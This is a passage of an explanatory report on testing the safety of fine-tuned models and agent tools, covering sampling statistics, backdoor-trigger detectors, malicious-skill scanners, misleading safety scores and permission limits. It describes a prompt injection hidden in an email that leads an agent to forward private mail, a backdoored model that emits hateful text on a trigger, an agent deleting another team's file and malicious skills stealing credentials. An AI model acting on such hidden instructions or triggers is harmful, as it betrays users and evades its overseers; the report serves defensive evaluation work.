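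Suppose the base model helps with 6 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tune helps with 30. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the fine-tune helps with none of the 300, its true rate on such requests could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a public service that received 10,000 of them might give 100 harmful answers.

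Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester should run every prompt several times to measure how much the results vary, though five answers to each of 300 prompts don't count as 1,500 independent tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found enough variation between repeated tests of a single model to change a researcher's conclusion. A publisher who retrains a model, even on the same data, needs to test it again, because a new random seed can change the result.

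Automatic judges can mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones, so the tester should also read a sample of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second language model to look for incoherent text in bulk, measuring how predictable each answer's wording was. A tester can report incoherent answers separately, since they suggest a model is broken but not necessarily dangerous.

A model that will control tools also needs testing with those tools. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that a model that gives safe written answers may still take unsafe actions. To test an email assistant, the tester could set up a fake mailbox, hide an instruction in one message, and check whether the model forwards private mail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues more generally that safety depends on the users and the surrounding system as well as the model. For example,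 the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

### Hidden triggers

A comparison with the base model can miss behaviour that an attacker has hidden behind a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a research model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular marker, and is helpful and harmless otherwise. Test prompts without the marker won't reveal the problem, no matter how many times they are run.

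Researchers have made progress in finding triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to produce a fixed output in response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as the topic of a conversation.

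Another method looks for traces of a trigger in the changes fine-tuning made to a model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method flagged every model with a hidden trigger in its tests. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained with a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. A correction removed both false alarms. But published fine-tunes vary in many other ways, and for one of the model families tested, the alarm threshold relied on a single clean model, so it is too early to know how many false alarms the method would raise on a site like Hugging Face.

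### Who does the testing

Outside tests of a product often give different results from its publisher's own. SkillFortify caught 93% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of 270 harmless ones in its developer's evaluation, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026). When Wang and colleagues tested it, it caught 25% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 50% of harmless ones. The developer had used artificial skills, and the harmless ones were deliberately written to contain nothing suspicious. The outside test may have been too harsh because it used only the main instruction files, but its result is a better warning of what could happen with unfamiliar skills.

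For models, government institutes such as AISI and public trackers such as Gray Swan's provide results that the developers did not produce. They also test several models in the same way, so the models are easier to compare. Outside evaluators can still make mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that several of the most cited tests needed substantial correction after independent audits.

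Published incident records add evidence from real attacks, but they help only if registries and users act on them. The security company JFrog had reported one of Unit 42's five skills in March 2026, but ClawHub still offered it in mid-May. The records also reflect a few large campaigns, so a scanner can do well on past incidents and still miss a different kind of attack. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, and most of the 703 delivered malware in much the same way. VirusTotal caught 99% of those, but only three of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly.

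### How safety scores can mislead

A developer can improve a safety score by training a model on the test's questions or on very similar ones. A model that learns to refuse 300 published requests may still answer them when they are reworded. An evaluator can check for this by keeping some prompts private and comparing the model's results on the published and private prompts. Keeping prompts private makes it harder for outsiders to spot errors in the test, so a second evaluator should be able to inspect the private ones.

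Selective reporting can make a model look safe without any special training. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on three safety tests for agents and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But it was second-worst at resisting hidden instructions. On the third test, R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour, getting only 4% of those cases right. Someone promoting the model could report only the AgentHarm result without stating anything false.

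Even the AgentHarm result is ambiguous, because the score improves when a model fails to complete a harmful task, whether it refused or was unable to do it. A small model may appear safe because it is incompetent, and a more capable successor that refuses just as often would score worse.

R-Judge's main score has a different weakness. In the test, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. The main score, F1, combines those two rates, so the program would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

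Safety scores can also rise simply because models become more capable. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They combined 12 ability tests into a single capability score and compared it with results on various safety tests. Across chat models from 2024 and earlier, the capability score had a correlation of 62% with Chatbot Arena and 79% with MT-Bench. Developers had used both to measure alignment with human preferences. The ability tests had an average correlation of 68% with each other, so these supposed safety measures behaved much like more ability tests.

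The newer study of agent tests found that the link between capability and safety scores depends on which safety score is used. On R-Judge, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 with the ability to recognise safe records. The latter correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so testing more models may change whether a test appears to measure capability. Before relying on a safety score, a developer should find out which behaviour it measures, how a model that always refused would score, and who chose which results to publish.

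### Limiting what a tool can do

Every check sometimes fails, so the harm a bad tool can do also matters. Suppose a tool has a 1.9% chance of being malicious and could steal $500,000, the amount one developer lost to the fake Cursor extension. The expected loss is $9,500. If the tool passes the assumed scanner, the expected loss falls to about $1,000. If the developer skips the scan but lets the tool reach only an account holding $5,000, the expected loss is $95. The two measures work well together, but limiting access still helps when the scanner and every popularity signal are wrong.

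Giving a tool access only to what its job requires limits the harm it can do if it is malicious. A skill that converts documents needs only to read one folder and write to another. If it can't connect to the internet or open the user's password files, a malicious version has little to steal and no direct way to send it anywhere. Many skills ask for more access than they need. SkillSpector's most common type of warning was for excessive permissions, which it gave to 14% of the skills in the ClawHub dataset, about half of which had passed the registry's final review.

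Restricting a skill usually means restricting the agent that uses it. Unit 42 points out that OpenClaw does not separate a skill's authority from the agent's, so an installed skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. A user can run the agent in a container or under a separate computer account, with its own passwords and only the files it needs. Making the installed skills read-only also helps. Truong-Le and colleagues describe research in which malicious instructions led an agent to insert code into a harmless skill. The proposed defence was to stop the agent from changing skill files.

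Some tools need dangerous permissions to be useful. An email server such as postmark-mcp can't work without internet access, but a company could allow it to send mail only to approved addresses, which would have stopped the hidden copies. LiteLLM needs keys for AI services, but the keys can have a low spending limit and an early expiry date. Unit 42 also recommends watching a skill's internet connections and comparing them with its documentation. This can reveal a theft in progress but may not stop the first one.

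Agents need limits that protect against their own mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file could not have done so with read-only access to that file. Asking a person to approve deletions and payments offers similar protection, as long as the requests are rare.

Restricting permissions does little to prevent bad advice. The skill that recommended financial products for a commission needed only to read a web page and answer questions, and its publisher could change the recommendations at any time. A fine-tuned model that tells a user how to make a weapon needs no access to files or the internet. To address these harms, a company has to test or filter the answers.
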